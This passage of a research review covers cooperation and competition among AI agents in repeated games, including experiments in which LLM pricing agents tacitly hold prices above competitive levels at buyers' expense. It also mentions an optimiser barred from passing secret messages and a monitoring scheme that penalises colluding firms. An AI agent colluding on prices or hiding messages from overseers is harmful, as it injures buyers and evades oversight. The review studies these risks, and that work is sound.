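When a selfish A plays a B whose weight is 0.5, one round of mutual defection is not enough to deter A, but two rounds are enough if the discount factor δ satisfies δ + δ² ≥ 1. B must also be willing to carry out the punishment, even though it would score more in the current round by giving in. Both conditions hold when δ is at least about 0.62. An agent that cares more about its partner finds it harder to discipline a selfish one, because the punishment hurts the agent's own score more. If B's weight is 1, the same scheme requires a δ of at least about 0.87.

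The table shows when each pattern is an equilibrium of the repeated game. The thresholds in the second and third rows are for the punishments just described.

| Weights of A and B | Permanent mutual defection | Equal cooperation | A always defects, B always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | At any δ | δ ≥ 0.5 | Never |
| 0 and 0.5 | Never | δ ≥ 0.62 | At any δ |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Never | δ ≥ 0.33 | At any δ |
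| 1 and 1 | Never | At any δ | Never |
| −1 and −1 | At any δ | Never | Never |

Giving both agents a weight of 0.5 removes the worst outcome for the pair and makes equal cooperation easier to sustain. But it also adds an exploitative outcome that a selfish B would never accept, because B would rather defect and get 1. Whether the agents reach equal cooperation or exploitation still depends on their beliefs and learning rules.

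### Agents that want to win

In the last row of the table, each agent's score is its own payoff minus its partner's. Telling an agent to beat the other side effectively gives it this objective. The game is then zero-sum, meaning whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

Two such agents cannot cooperate in equilibrium, however patient they are. Each can guarantee itself a score of at least 0 by always defecting, and their scores add up to 0, so both score exactly 0 in any equilibrium. Suppose the agents have a plan that includes some cooperation, and B is due to cooperate in the first round that includes any. If A always defects instead, it scores 0 before that round, 5 in that round, and at least 0 afterwards. A's total is then above 0, so the plan cannot be an equilibrium.

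Milder rivalry makes cooperation harder without ruling it out. For equal weights below 1/4, permanent mutual defection is a credible threat, and the grim-trigger calculation gives a threshold of

δ ≥ (2 − 3w)/(4 − w).

The minimum discount factor for cooperation is 0.5 for selfish agents. It rises to 0.65 when each agent gives the other's payoff a weight (w) of −0.25, to 0.78 at w = −0.5, and to 1 at w = −1. At a discount factor of 0.75, two selfish agents could cooperate, but two agents with w = −0.5 could not. Selfish and competitive agents both defect in a single round, so a one-round test would not reveal the difference between the two instructions.

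Research on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma makes a related distinction between partners and rivals, which are types of strategy rather than objective. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) defines a partner as a strategy that achieves mutual cooperation, and a rival as one that never lets its co-player do better than it does. A partner also punishes defection, so a co-player who defects earns less than it would from mutual cooperation. According to *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024), a player facing a partner maximises its own payoff by cooperating fully.

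A partner may have to tolerate some inequality. In *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies can foster or destroy cooperation* (2018), the biologist Martin Nowak explains that a co-player can exploit a partner to some extent, but earns less that way than by cooperating throughout. An agent with a weight of −1 would not tolerate this inequality, because it would care only that the co-player got ahead.

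Being a partner therefore doesn't require any concern for the other side. A selfish agent can follow a partner strategy because it raises its own payoff, while an agent that puts a high weight on the other player's payoff may fail as a partner if it is unwilling to punish. A strategy can also be both a partner and a rival. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation and keeps any opponent from getting more than one defection ahead, but only if neither player makes mistakes. Murase and Baek searched exhaustively for strategies that are both partners and rivals and identified one they call CAPRI (cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise), which did well in simulated populations under a wide range of conditions.

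### What a learning agent should aim for

Selfish objectives also affect how agents learn. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of players that remember only the previous round and occasionally test a small change to their strategies. A selfish learner adopts the change only if it raises the learner's own payoff.

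Pairs of selfish learners played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Of 100,000 pairs with random starting strategies, only about 6% ended up in mutual cooperation, and most of the others in mutual defection.

McAvoy and colleagues compared this with a fairness-minded learner, which mostly adopts changes that raise the total payoff when the players' payoffs are close together and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. If just one player learned this way, most pairs reached mutual cooperation, even when the other player was selfish.

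Suppose a fairness-minded learner and a selfish learner both start out always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the fairness-minded learner looks for a higher total and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first. But once it cooperates more often after its partner has cooperated than after its partner has defected, the selfish learner can earn more by cooperating too. Each step toward cooperation increases the benefit of the next, until both cooperate. Two selfish learners that started out always defecting kept defecting.

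The learner needs to aim for both a high total payoff and equal payoffs. A learner that cared only about the total (w = 1) tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. One that cared only about equality got equal but low payoffs. One that combined fairness with selfishness did about as well as a purely selfish learner. Under the successful rule, unlike with any fixed weight, the learner stops being generous when its partner gets ahead.

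Two agents with weights of 0.5 would be playing a Chicken game. In the simulations, pairs of selfish learners in games with that ranking of payoffs often ended with one player always cooperating and the other always defecting, while fairness-minded learning usually led to a fair and efficient pattern. Agents that learn the way the selfish pairs did, but to raise their weighted scores, might also end up in the one-sided pattern.

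Learning for fairness takes time to outcompete selfish learning. McAvoy and colleagues let learning rules compete, and the more successful rules spread. If players judged a rule after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. If they judged it after about 60 steps, even a small group of fairness-minded learners could drive selfish learning out. An owner who reviews an agent's results too early would therefore pick the wrong rule. An agent using the fairness-minded rule also has to know its partner's payoff, which is hard to observe in a setting like the data trade.

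People seem to have an objective similar to that of fairness-minded learners. In the experiment by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, participants facing a strongly extortionate or strongly generous program cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% of the time with the extortionate one. McAvoy and colleagues point out that selfish learning cannot explain this difference, because cooperating fully would have earned participants the most against either program. In simulations of the same situation, fairness-minded learners also failed to cooperate fully with extortioners.

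An owner who wants only a high payoff can still benefit from giving an agent some concern for its partner's payoff. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies this in the stag hunt. Suppose hunting together pays each player 2, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone pays −2. A selfish player should hunt only if it is at least 75% confident that its partner will. A player that values its partner's payoff as much as its own needs only 37.5% confidence, because it also counts the partner's loss from hunting alone. It is therefore more likely to start hunting, its partner learns that hunting is safe, and both end up with 2.

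Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player stag hunts, raising either player's concern for the other makes joint hunting more likely to emerge from learning. In their experiments with simple two-player games, making one player prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. The effect was less reliable in larger or more complicated games:

- When one player was connected to all the others and they had no other connections, making only that central player prosocial greatly helped the group.
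- When all five players were connected, one prosocial player had little influence.
- When the least effort by any of five players determined everyone's result, the group usually failed even if all five were prosocial.

The stag hunt suits prosocial agents because nobody gains by betraying a partner that hunts. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma. They note that even in a stag hunt, an agent does better to play selfishly if its partner won't adapt.

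### Almost the right objective

Agents can reach a bad outcome even when their objectives are very similar. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) imagine two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two. The public and both agents want the service to be as good as possible, but each agent also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they tie.

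If both choose 7, each scores 9. An agent that drops to 6 scores 10, because it loses 1 in quality but gains 2 in bonus. The other agent then does better by undercutting it, and the same incentive exists at every level above 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each scores 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that typical learning algorithms based only on the agent's own score would end up there.

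A smaller bonus doesn't necessarily help. With a bonus of 0.1 and quality adjustable in steps of 0.01, undercutting by one step loses an agent 0.01 and gains it 0.05. Each agent's score would be within 0.1 of the public's objective, but the agents would still undercut each other until quality reached its minimum.

This has the same structure as the Traveler's Dilemma in *CoopEval*, where cooperation between sellers kept prices high, but here cooperation benefits the users of the service.

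A weight w on the partner's score also changes the equilibria in this game. With the bonus of 4, undercutting by one step raises an agent's own score by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3, so it isn't worthwhile once w exceeds 1/3. At w = 0.5, both agents choosing 7 is an equilibrium. Every other matching pair of qualities is also an equilibrium, including 0 and 0, because an agent that raises its quality alone only gives its partner the bonus. The same weight that exposes an agent to exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma allows an excellent outcome here but doesn't guarantee it.

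### Cooperative and aggressive instructions

Prompts usually instruct a language model to be cooperative, competitive or selfish without specifying a weight, and the model's training affects how it interprets those words. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. GPT-4o then turned the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

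Willis and colleagues used three prompt styles and collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, style and attitude. The default style described the game directly. The refined style also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The story style first presented the dilemma as a practical situation, such as a trade negotiation. Average payoffs per round were as follows:

| Model and prompt style | Two cooperative agents, each | Two aggressive agents, each | Aggressive agent, cooperative agent |
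|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 3.00 | 1.81 | 2.09, 1.55 |
| GPT-4o, refined | 2.99 | 2.20 | 2.57, 2.53 |
| GPT-4o, story | 2.82 | 1.65 | 2.29, 2.08 |
| Claude, default | 2.99 | 1.56 | 1.42, 1.41 |
| Claude, refined | 2.86 | 1.87 | 2.18, 2.10 |
| Claude, story | 2.64 | 1.64 | 2.24, 2.02 |

In every row, an aggressive agent earned more than its cooperative opponent but less than a cooperative agent would have earned in its place. The cooperative strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat, so they stopped cooperating when the other side defected. They behaved like partners rather than agents that give the opponent's payoff a fixed weight, which explains why the lowest payoff for a cooperative agent was 1.41 and not 0.

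Instructing the models to be aggressive made a large difference, but cooperative instructions produced almost the same results as neutral ones. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either have trouble distinguishing a cooperative attitude from a neutral one in this game or tend to cooperate by default, perhaps because of how developers trained them.

In simulated populations of 12 agents, attitudes that earned more tended to replace the others. Each attitude started with equal numbers of agents, so chance alone would let aggression take over in a third of the runs. Aggression took over in 13% to 19% of runs with GPT-4o, depending on the prompt style, and in 4% with Claude's default strategies.

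The starting population strongly affected the outcome. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive, GPT-4o's default strategies led to an entirely aggressive population in 66% of runs, about what chance would produce. With these strategies, an aggressive agent earned 1.81 against an aggressive opponent, while a cooperative agent earned 1.55 against the same opponent. A cooperative minority therefore did well only when its members met each other.

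Random errors usually made aggression more successful. When each chosen action had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive agents took over in 28% of the balanced runs with GPT-4o's refined strategies, compared with 19% without errors. Willis and colleagues suggest that this happens because an opponent cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accident.

Self-criticism made GPT-4o's aggressive strategies more competitive by making them cooperate more. Their payoff against cooperative agents rose from 2.09 to 2.57, and the cooperative agents' payoff rose from 1.55 to 2.53, so the agents labelled as aggressive had become much less exploitative. Willis and colleagues nevertheless consider the increase in competitiveness potentially dangerous.

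### When the prompt states no objective

Language models can also behave as though they had an objective that nobody gave them. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested one model from each of five developers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a disaster would wipe out everyone's remaining savings with a known probability.

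When there is no chance of a penalty for missing the target, every unit a player contributes is a loss. Four of the five models contributed anyway. A player that contributed its equal share of 20 units lost half of its savings.

The original prompt used the term "climate account" and included a statement that the group must reach its target, but it did not specify what the players should aim for. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the suggestive language with neutral wording, contributions did not fall. When they added to the neutral prompt that only the player's own final payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk.

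Even with a selfish objective, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from contributing little at low risk to contributing its equal share at high risk. Several models could correctly identify the choice with the higher expected payoff, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk. No model consistently chose the most profitable response to scripted partners. An owner who gives an agent a selfish objective may therefore get a less generous agent that still doesn't pursue the owner's payoff competently.

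Generous behaviour may not last if users replace the agents that earn less. Within a group, the player that contributes less keeps more, whether or not the group reaches its target. Huynh and colleagues simulated selection within a single group of six and found that it favoured the model that contributed least and made groups fail more often. In a population of 30 whose members met in random groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its equal share. A model's success there depended less on out-earning the other players in a group and more on whether its groups reached the target.

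### Training an objective into a model

An owner can also train the objective into the model itself. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) made two versions of GPT-4o this way. They calculated what a player with a given objective should do in a trust game, an ultimatum game and a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tuned the model on those choices.

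One version learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned to balance its own payoff against a moral rule inspired by Kant, which asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Economists usually express this rule by giving a weight κ (kappa) to the payoff that an agent would get if its partner copied its action:

score = (1 − κ) × actual payoff + κ × payoff if the partner did the same

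With the standard payoffs, an agent that doesn't randomise prefers to cooperate with a cooperator once κ exceeds 1/2, because defecting then scores 5 − 4κ, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. It prefers to cooperate with a defector once κ exceeds 1/3. Values between 1/3 and 1/2 again produce a game of Chicken, even though the partner's payoff doesn't enter the score. Moral concern of this kind can therefore lead to exploitation for the same reason as concern for the partner.

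The original GPT-4o cooperated more than a payoff maximiser would and responded little to incentives. Small training sets moved a self-interested version and a moral version towards their intended objectives, and the differences carried over to situations outside the training games. Both versions approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people. The self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car if family members would be riding in it, while the moral version did not change its answer. In a simulated market, the moral version set lower prices than both the original model and the self-interested version.

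This is better evidence of a stable objective than an agent's behaviour in a single game, because the training examples did not include cars or prices. It is weaker evidence of what happens when the moral version repeatedly meets a partner that wants to exploit it. In the calculation above, an agent with κ above 1/2 cooperates in a single round whatever its partner does, so it would still need to be willing to punish a partner that exploits it.

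### Goals or wording?

The main objection to prompt experiments is that wording and layout may affect the results as much as the goal does. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, using ten-round games with the standard payoffs. They gave every agent the same description, which said it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. They varied only the layout of the prompt, using prose, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each condition 30 times.

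When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those with the bulleted description cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the prose description. The gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Layout also affected how GPT-5.2 played against a program that always cooperated. The agent with the table earned 2.00 more per round than the one with prose, although both had the same goal. Cooperating with this program earns 3 and defecting earns 5, so the largest possible difference is 2. The agent with the table must therefore have defected in practically every round, while the one with prose cooperated.

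In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, two cooperative agents written by GPT-4o cooperated 100% of the time, and two aggressive ones cooperated 30% of the time. Changing the goal therefore made a difference of 70 percentage points, slightly less than changing the layout did for GPT-5.2. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but it is enough to cast doubt on any result from a single prompt.

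Seemingly minor choices of wording and framing can also change how agents behave. Ye and colleagues found that moral language in the instructions raised cooperation, while how the game's history was formatted made little difference. When Willis and colleagues framed the dilemma as scientists deciding whether to share their findings, Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy. It stopped refusing when they changed the setting to commercial engineering.

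The choice of model can matter more than the personality in the prompt. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave 20 personalities to four small open models, which played 15-round sessions with GPT-4.1 mini for the standard payoffs. Both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Trusting and dutiful personalities cooperated most consistently, but two models, phi4 and Ministral 3, cooperated in every round of most sessions, whichever personality they had. The personalities described as analytical exploited their partner more often, though there were only two.

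These findings are compatible with goals having an effect. In a repeated game, an agent that wants to maximise its payoff may have good reason to cooperate or defect, depending on what it expects its partner to do. The objective given by Ye and colleagues left that choice open, and the layout was apparently the deciding factor. In the game used by Huynh and colleagues, a selfish objective has only one best action when the risk is zero. In that case, stating the objective made a difference but neutral wording did not. The results of Willis and colleagues also support an effect of goals, since two cooperative agents earned more than two aggressive ones in every combination of model and prompt style, although the size of the gap varied.

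An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of a goal has to vary the wording used to express it. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) did this with GPT models, using cooperative, competitive, altruistic, selfish and control prompts. It varied features of the prompts that should not affect their meaning and tested whether the groups still differed in how often they cooperated. Ye and colleagues' results also support comparing model families, because a test on DeepSeek-V3.2 alone would have suggested that layout hardly matters.

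## Pricing agents: cooperation among sellers at buyers' expense

When two companies let agents set the prices of competing products, the agents face a game much like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. Cooperation between the sellers is collusion because it makes their buyers pay more.

Pricing is also the case researchers can measure best. Economic theory predicts the price sellers would charge if they competed in a single round and the price a monopolist who owned all the products would charge, so researchers can place any result on a scale between the two.

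### A scale from competition to monopoly

Many of the experiments use a simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Each seller offers one product that costs 1 per unit to supply, and all sellers set their prices at the same time. Buyers prefer cheaper products, but their tastes differ, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rivals loses only some of its customers. The share of buyers who choose seller i is

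share of i = exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of exp((2 − p_j)/0.25) over all sellers j),

where p_i is the seller's price and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. A seller's profit is its share multiplied by its price minus 1. This gives the following benchmarks:

| | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Monopoly price | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| Profit of each seller at the competitive price | 0.223 | 0.081 |
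| Profit of each seller at the monopoly price | 0.337 | 0.201 |
| Highest profit from undercutting the monopoly price once | 0.412 | 0.355 |
| Discount factor at which grim trigger sustains the monopoly price | 0.39 | 0.56 |

The last row comes from the same calculation as the threshold of 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Four sellers need more patience than two because a seller gains more, relative to the profit it puts at risk, by undercutting three rivals than by undercutting one.

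The collusion index converts profits into a single number:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Four sellers that earn 0.16 each would score about 0.66.

The index can mislead when prices rise above the monopoly level, because so many buyers then leave that profits fall again. Four sellers that all charge 3.00 earn 0.034 each and score −0.40. Four sellers that charge what the product costs them earn nothing and score −0.68. Both scores are negative, even though buyers do very well in the second market and worse than under a monopoly in the first, so anyone using the index also has to check the price.

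### From Q-learning to language models

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning programs compete in this market. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given the prices in the previous round. After each round, it adjusts the estimate for the price it just charged towards the profit it earned plus the discounted profit it estimates for later rounds. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and these random picks become less frequent over time.

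The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they ended up with prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other punished it, and both later returned to the high price, as in the punishment strategies of the folk theorem. But learning took a very long time, and Calvano and colleagues considered it complete only when the programs' preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds.

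Language models don't need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in the same two-seller market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw a history of recent rounds and its own short notes. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although the prompt did not mention coordination. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high prices rose. The agents often wrote in their notes that they were concerned about price wars, which may explain why they avoided undercutting, although a model's written reasons don't always match what produced its decision.

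Researchers disagree about how to interpret such high prices. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin show that prices can look collusive simply because the programs stopped exploring before they found that a lower price would have earned more. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes show that the outcome depends on how the program learns, particularly on whether it also learns from the profits it would have earned at other prices.

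As with exploitation, a high price may be an equilibrium or a mistake. Buyers pay the same either way, but a high price caused by poor exploration could fall as soon as one seller upgrades its software, while one sustained by punishment should remain after the upgrade.

### A patient seller and a short-sighted one

In these early experiments, both sellers had the same objective. But one company might want its agent to maximise this month's profit while another wants to maximise profit over several years, just as companies give their managers different incentives. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such agents compete.

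Their sellers were copies of an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The prompt gave each seller a discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. Each seller also saw its own results and its rival's past prices, but not the formula for demand. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds at the latest. Ten runs of each pairing produced these averages:

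| Pair | Average price | Above the competitive price by |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two short-sighted sellers | 1.47 | 0% |

Grim trigger sustains a high price only if both sellers are patient enough, and a seller with a discount factor of 0 never is. Read strictly, the theory therefore predicts a price of 1.47 for the mixed pair too. The price stayed higher because the patient seller kept its own price up. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted seller about 1.60. Against a rival charging 1.65, the most profitable price for a single round is about 1.55, so even a seller that ignores the future has no reason to drop to 1.47.

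At those two prices, the short-sighted seller earns 0.298 per round and the patient one 0.264. Both earn more than they would under competition, but the patient seller bears most of the cost of restraint. The short-sighted seller's owner would still earn more with a patient seller, because two patient sellers pricing at 1.80 would earn about 0.327 each.

Keppo and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per pairing. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, the mixed pair 2.00 and two short-sighted sellers 1.05. They regard this as the same pattern, which is true of prices, but 2.31 is far above the monopoly price of 1.92. If both sellers charged the average price, the two patient ones would earn 0.24 each, for a collusion index of 0.14, while the mixed pair would earn 0.33 each, for an index of 0.96. With this model, pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted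 one, rather than with another patient one, lowered prices for buyers and also brought the sellers' profits closer to what a cartel would earn.

Other differences between sellers had varied effects:

- When only one seller could see its rival's past prices, the average price was 1.58. A seller that cannot see a price cut cannot punish it. With the standard payoffs, the discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to two thirds if the partner detects only half of all defections.
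- When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices never settled. They ended at about 1.51 if the program had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning.
- When the 32-billion-parameter model faced a smaller version with 14 billion, the price was 1.78, almost as high as between equals, although it took more than twice as long to settle.

Adding patient sellers appeared to break up collusion. The average price was 2.00 with three sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. Keppo and colleagues report these prices as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but they compare all three with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, so the average prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above it. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but they were not close to full competition.

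### The same objective, different models

Keppo and colleagues mostly kept the model fixed and changed the stated objective. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) instead varied the model and gave every seller the same instruction, to maximise cumulative profit over the long run, so differences between the models reflect their dispositions.

Lee tested markets of four sellers, with each seller controlled by one of four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash. These were each developer's cheapest models, with reasoning set as low as possible. Of the 11 kinds of market, four used the same model for all four sellers, six used two models for two sellers each, and one used a different model for each seller. Lee ran each kind of market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and measured the last 50 rounds. The sellers could not communicate, but they saw all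 prices from the previous 20 rounds and kept short notes.

The single-model markets differed enormously:

| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Outcomes of the 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 near monopoly profit, 3 partly collusive |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 near monopoly profit, 4 priced far above monopoly |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 near monopoly profit, 5 partly collusive, 10 near competition |
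| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 near monopoly profit, 14 priced far above monopoly, 2 below cost |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted for all 200 rounds, usually above the monopoly level, so their negative index is not evidence that they competed. Their notes contained a rule for staying close to rivals but no calculation of profit. Buyers in these markets were slightly worse off than they would have been under a cartel.

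Four of the Gemini runs are relevant to the dispute about exploration. In these runs, all four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning 0.034 each. A single seller could have earned 0.49 in the next round by cutting its price to 2.00, and 0.20 even if the other three had matched it at once. The threat of a return to competition cannot explain why no seller tried a lower price, because each would have earned more than twice as much under competition. The agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but they had explored too little.

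The more profitable collusive runs are harder to interpret. After round 30, Gemini sellers cut their price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude sellers to only 18%. This weak punishment suggests that prices stayed high mostly because the sellers had stopped changing them. But Lee counted undercuts as small as one cent, and the models might respond differently to larger ones.

### Who sets the price and who profits

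In the mixed markets, the outcome depended on which models were present. The table compares each market's index with the average for the same models on their own, and then gives the index for each model's sellers separately:

| Market | Index | Average of the single-model markets | Index by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | Gemini 0.88, Claude 0.95 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | Gemini 0.59, DeepSeek 0.87 |
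| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | Claude 0.27, DeepSeek 0.39 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | Gemini 0.52, GPT 0.17 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | Claude 0.25, GPT −0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | GPT −0.48, DeepSeek 0.26 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | Claude 0.16, DeepSeek 0.12, Gemini 0.09, GPT −0.29 |

Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. DeepSeek sellers opened at 2.74 on average and GPT sellers at 1.87, with wide variation. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped adjusting theirs. In markets with two Gemini sellers, prices started high and were still high at that point. In markets that combined Claude with DeepSeek, DeepSeek's frequent cuts had pulled the price much further down by then.

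DeepSeek earned the most in the two-model markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, and each model earned more than any lower-ranked model it was paired with. Lee writes that the same order appears in the market with all four models, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there.

Apart from GPT, the models that did most to raise the price earned the least from it. In the Gemini and DeepSeek markets, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, each DeepSeek seller attracts about 25% of potential buyers and earns 0.197, while each Gemini seller attracts about 20% and earns 0.167. Gemini's high price lets DeepSeek sellers charge well above the competitive price and still be the cheaper option. Economists have long described this pattern among human firms. In a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues, a group of leading firms holds the price up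 by restricting output, and smaller firms earn more because they don't have to restrict theirs.

The DeepSeek sellers got about 60% of the gain over competition and the Gemini sellers about 40%, which is uneven but not clearly exploitative. It is also unclear whether keeping the higher price was a best reply for the Gemini sellers. If one of them had matched DeepSeek's price of 1.79 and no other seller had reacted, it would have earned 0.187 instead of 0.167. Keeping the higher price makes sense only if matching would have led to further price cuts.

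As Lee points out, the firm that led the price gained least, and the firm that gained most never raised its price. Regulators would therefore identify different firms depending on whether they looked for the price leader or the biggest gainer, though they might expect the two to be the same.

Prices also converged far less often with GPT sellers, in 11 of 100 runs compared with 102 of 120 runs without them. GPT sellers kept changing their prices slightly each round, and the other sellers reacted to every change.

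The effects of mixing models are less certain than the differences between the single-model markets. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the mixing effects is significant in Lee's main test, and only the drop in the market with all four models is significant in a second test. The Gemini and GPT result changed sign between the two batches of runs. Lee's ranking also comes from a single prompt, and Ye and colleagues' work on prompt layout suggests that another prompt could change it. Lee tested only cheap models with little reasoning, so the results don't show how the same developers' best models would behave.

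The experiment does establish that the stated objective alone determines very little of the outcome. Given the same sentence about long-run profit, one model produced an index of 0.79 and another 0.24. When a company instructs its agent to maximise profit, its choice of model is also, knowingly or not, a choice of disposition.

### Prompts tuned for profit

Companies can have another model revise a pricing agent's prompt until profits improve. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) tested whether this leads to collusion between two GPT-5.2 sellers in a market similar to that of Fish and colleagues.

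The sellers began with a basic instruction to maximise profit and explore a wide range of prices. After they played four markets of 30 rounds each, an optimising model read the records and wrote additional strategic advice for both sellers. The optimiser did this three times. Tian told it to give only general advice, without specific prices, and not to use the prompt to pass secret messages.

Prices became steadier and the sellers shared the profit more evenly, but total profit did not change significantly. The sellers had already been charging more than the competitive price before the optimisation began. After the third revision, each seller's profit was closer to its share under monopoly than at the start (p = 0.03), and the steadier behaviour carried over to four new markets.

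The advice to sellers was to consider their position relative to the competitor, follow the competitor's price upwards, keep a stable gap, avoid ties and return to the last good price after weak results. It did not mention collusion. Tian interprets these rules as tacit coordination, and following a rival upwards does support high prices. But some of the advice is what any shop might do, and one rule in the final version was to be cheaper than the leading seller, which two sellers cannot both do at once.

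The design makes coordination easier than it would be between real competitors, because the optimiser was set to maximise combined profit and gave both sellers the same advice. Two companies that each tuned a private prompt for their own profit might get a different result, since each optimiser could then favour undercutting if that raised its own seller's profit.

The experiment nevertheless shows a weakness in any rule that relies on reading prompts. These prompts contain no instruction to collude, and the effect of the advice appears only when both sellers follow it.

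### A written ban and an enforced one

Keppo and colleagues tested whether an instruction could prevent collusion instead of stabilizing it. They asked sellers run by GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The price set by two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost. It fell from 2.00 to 1.05 for the mixed pair, and from 2.09 to 1.44 for the pair with unequal access to data. Two short-sighted sellers were already pricing close to cost and hardly changed their prices.

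In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in a Cournot market, where sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Wang and Wu's theorem about memory and collusion also applies to such markets. In the paper's market, two firms could each make two products, and each firm had lower costs for one of them. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, with each mostly leaving one product to the other.

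The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- There was no rule.
- The prompt contained a written ban on collusion and market division.
- A program monitored the market and imposed penalties.

The penalties followed what Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a governance graph, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have and the events that change them. A firm starts in good standing. If the monitoring program detects signs of market division in the published quantities, the firm receives a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit in a round, and as a last resort a temporary suspension. Better behaviour restores its standing. The program never alters a firm's decisions, and every firm sees its current status in its prompt.

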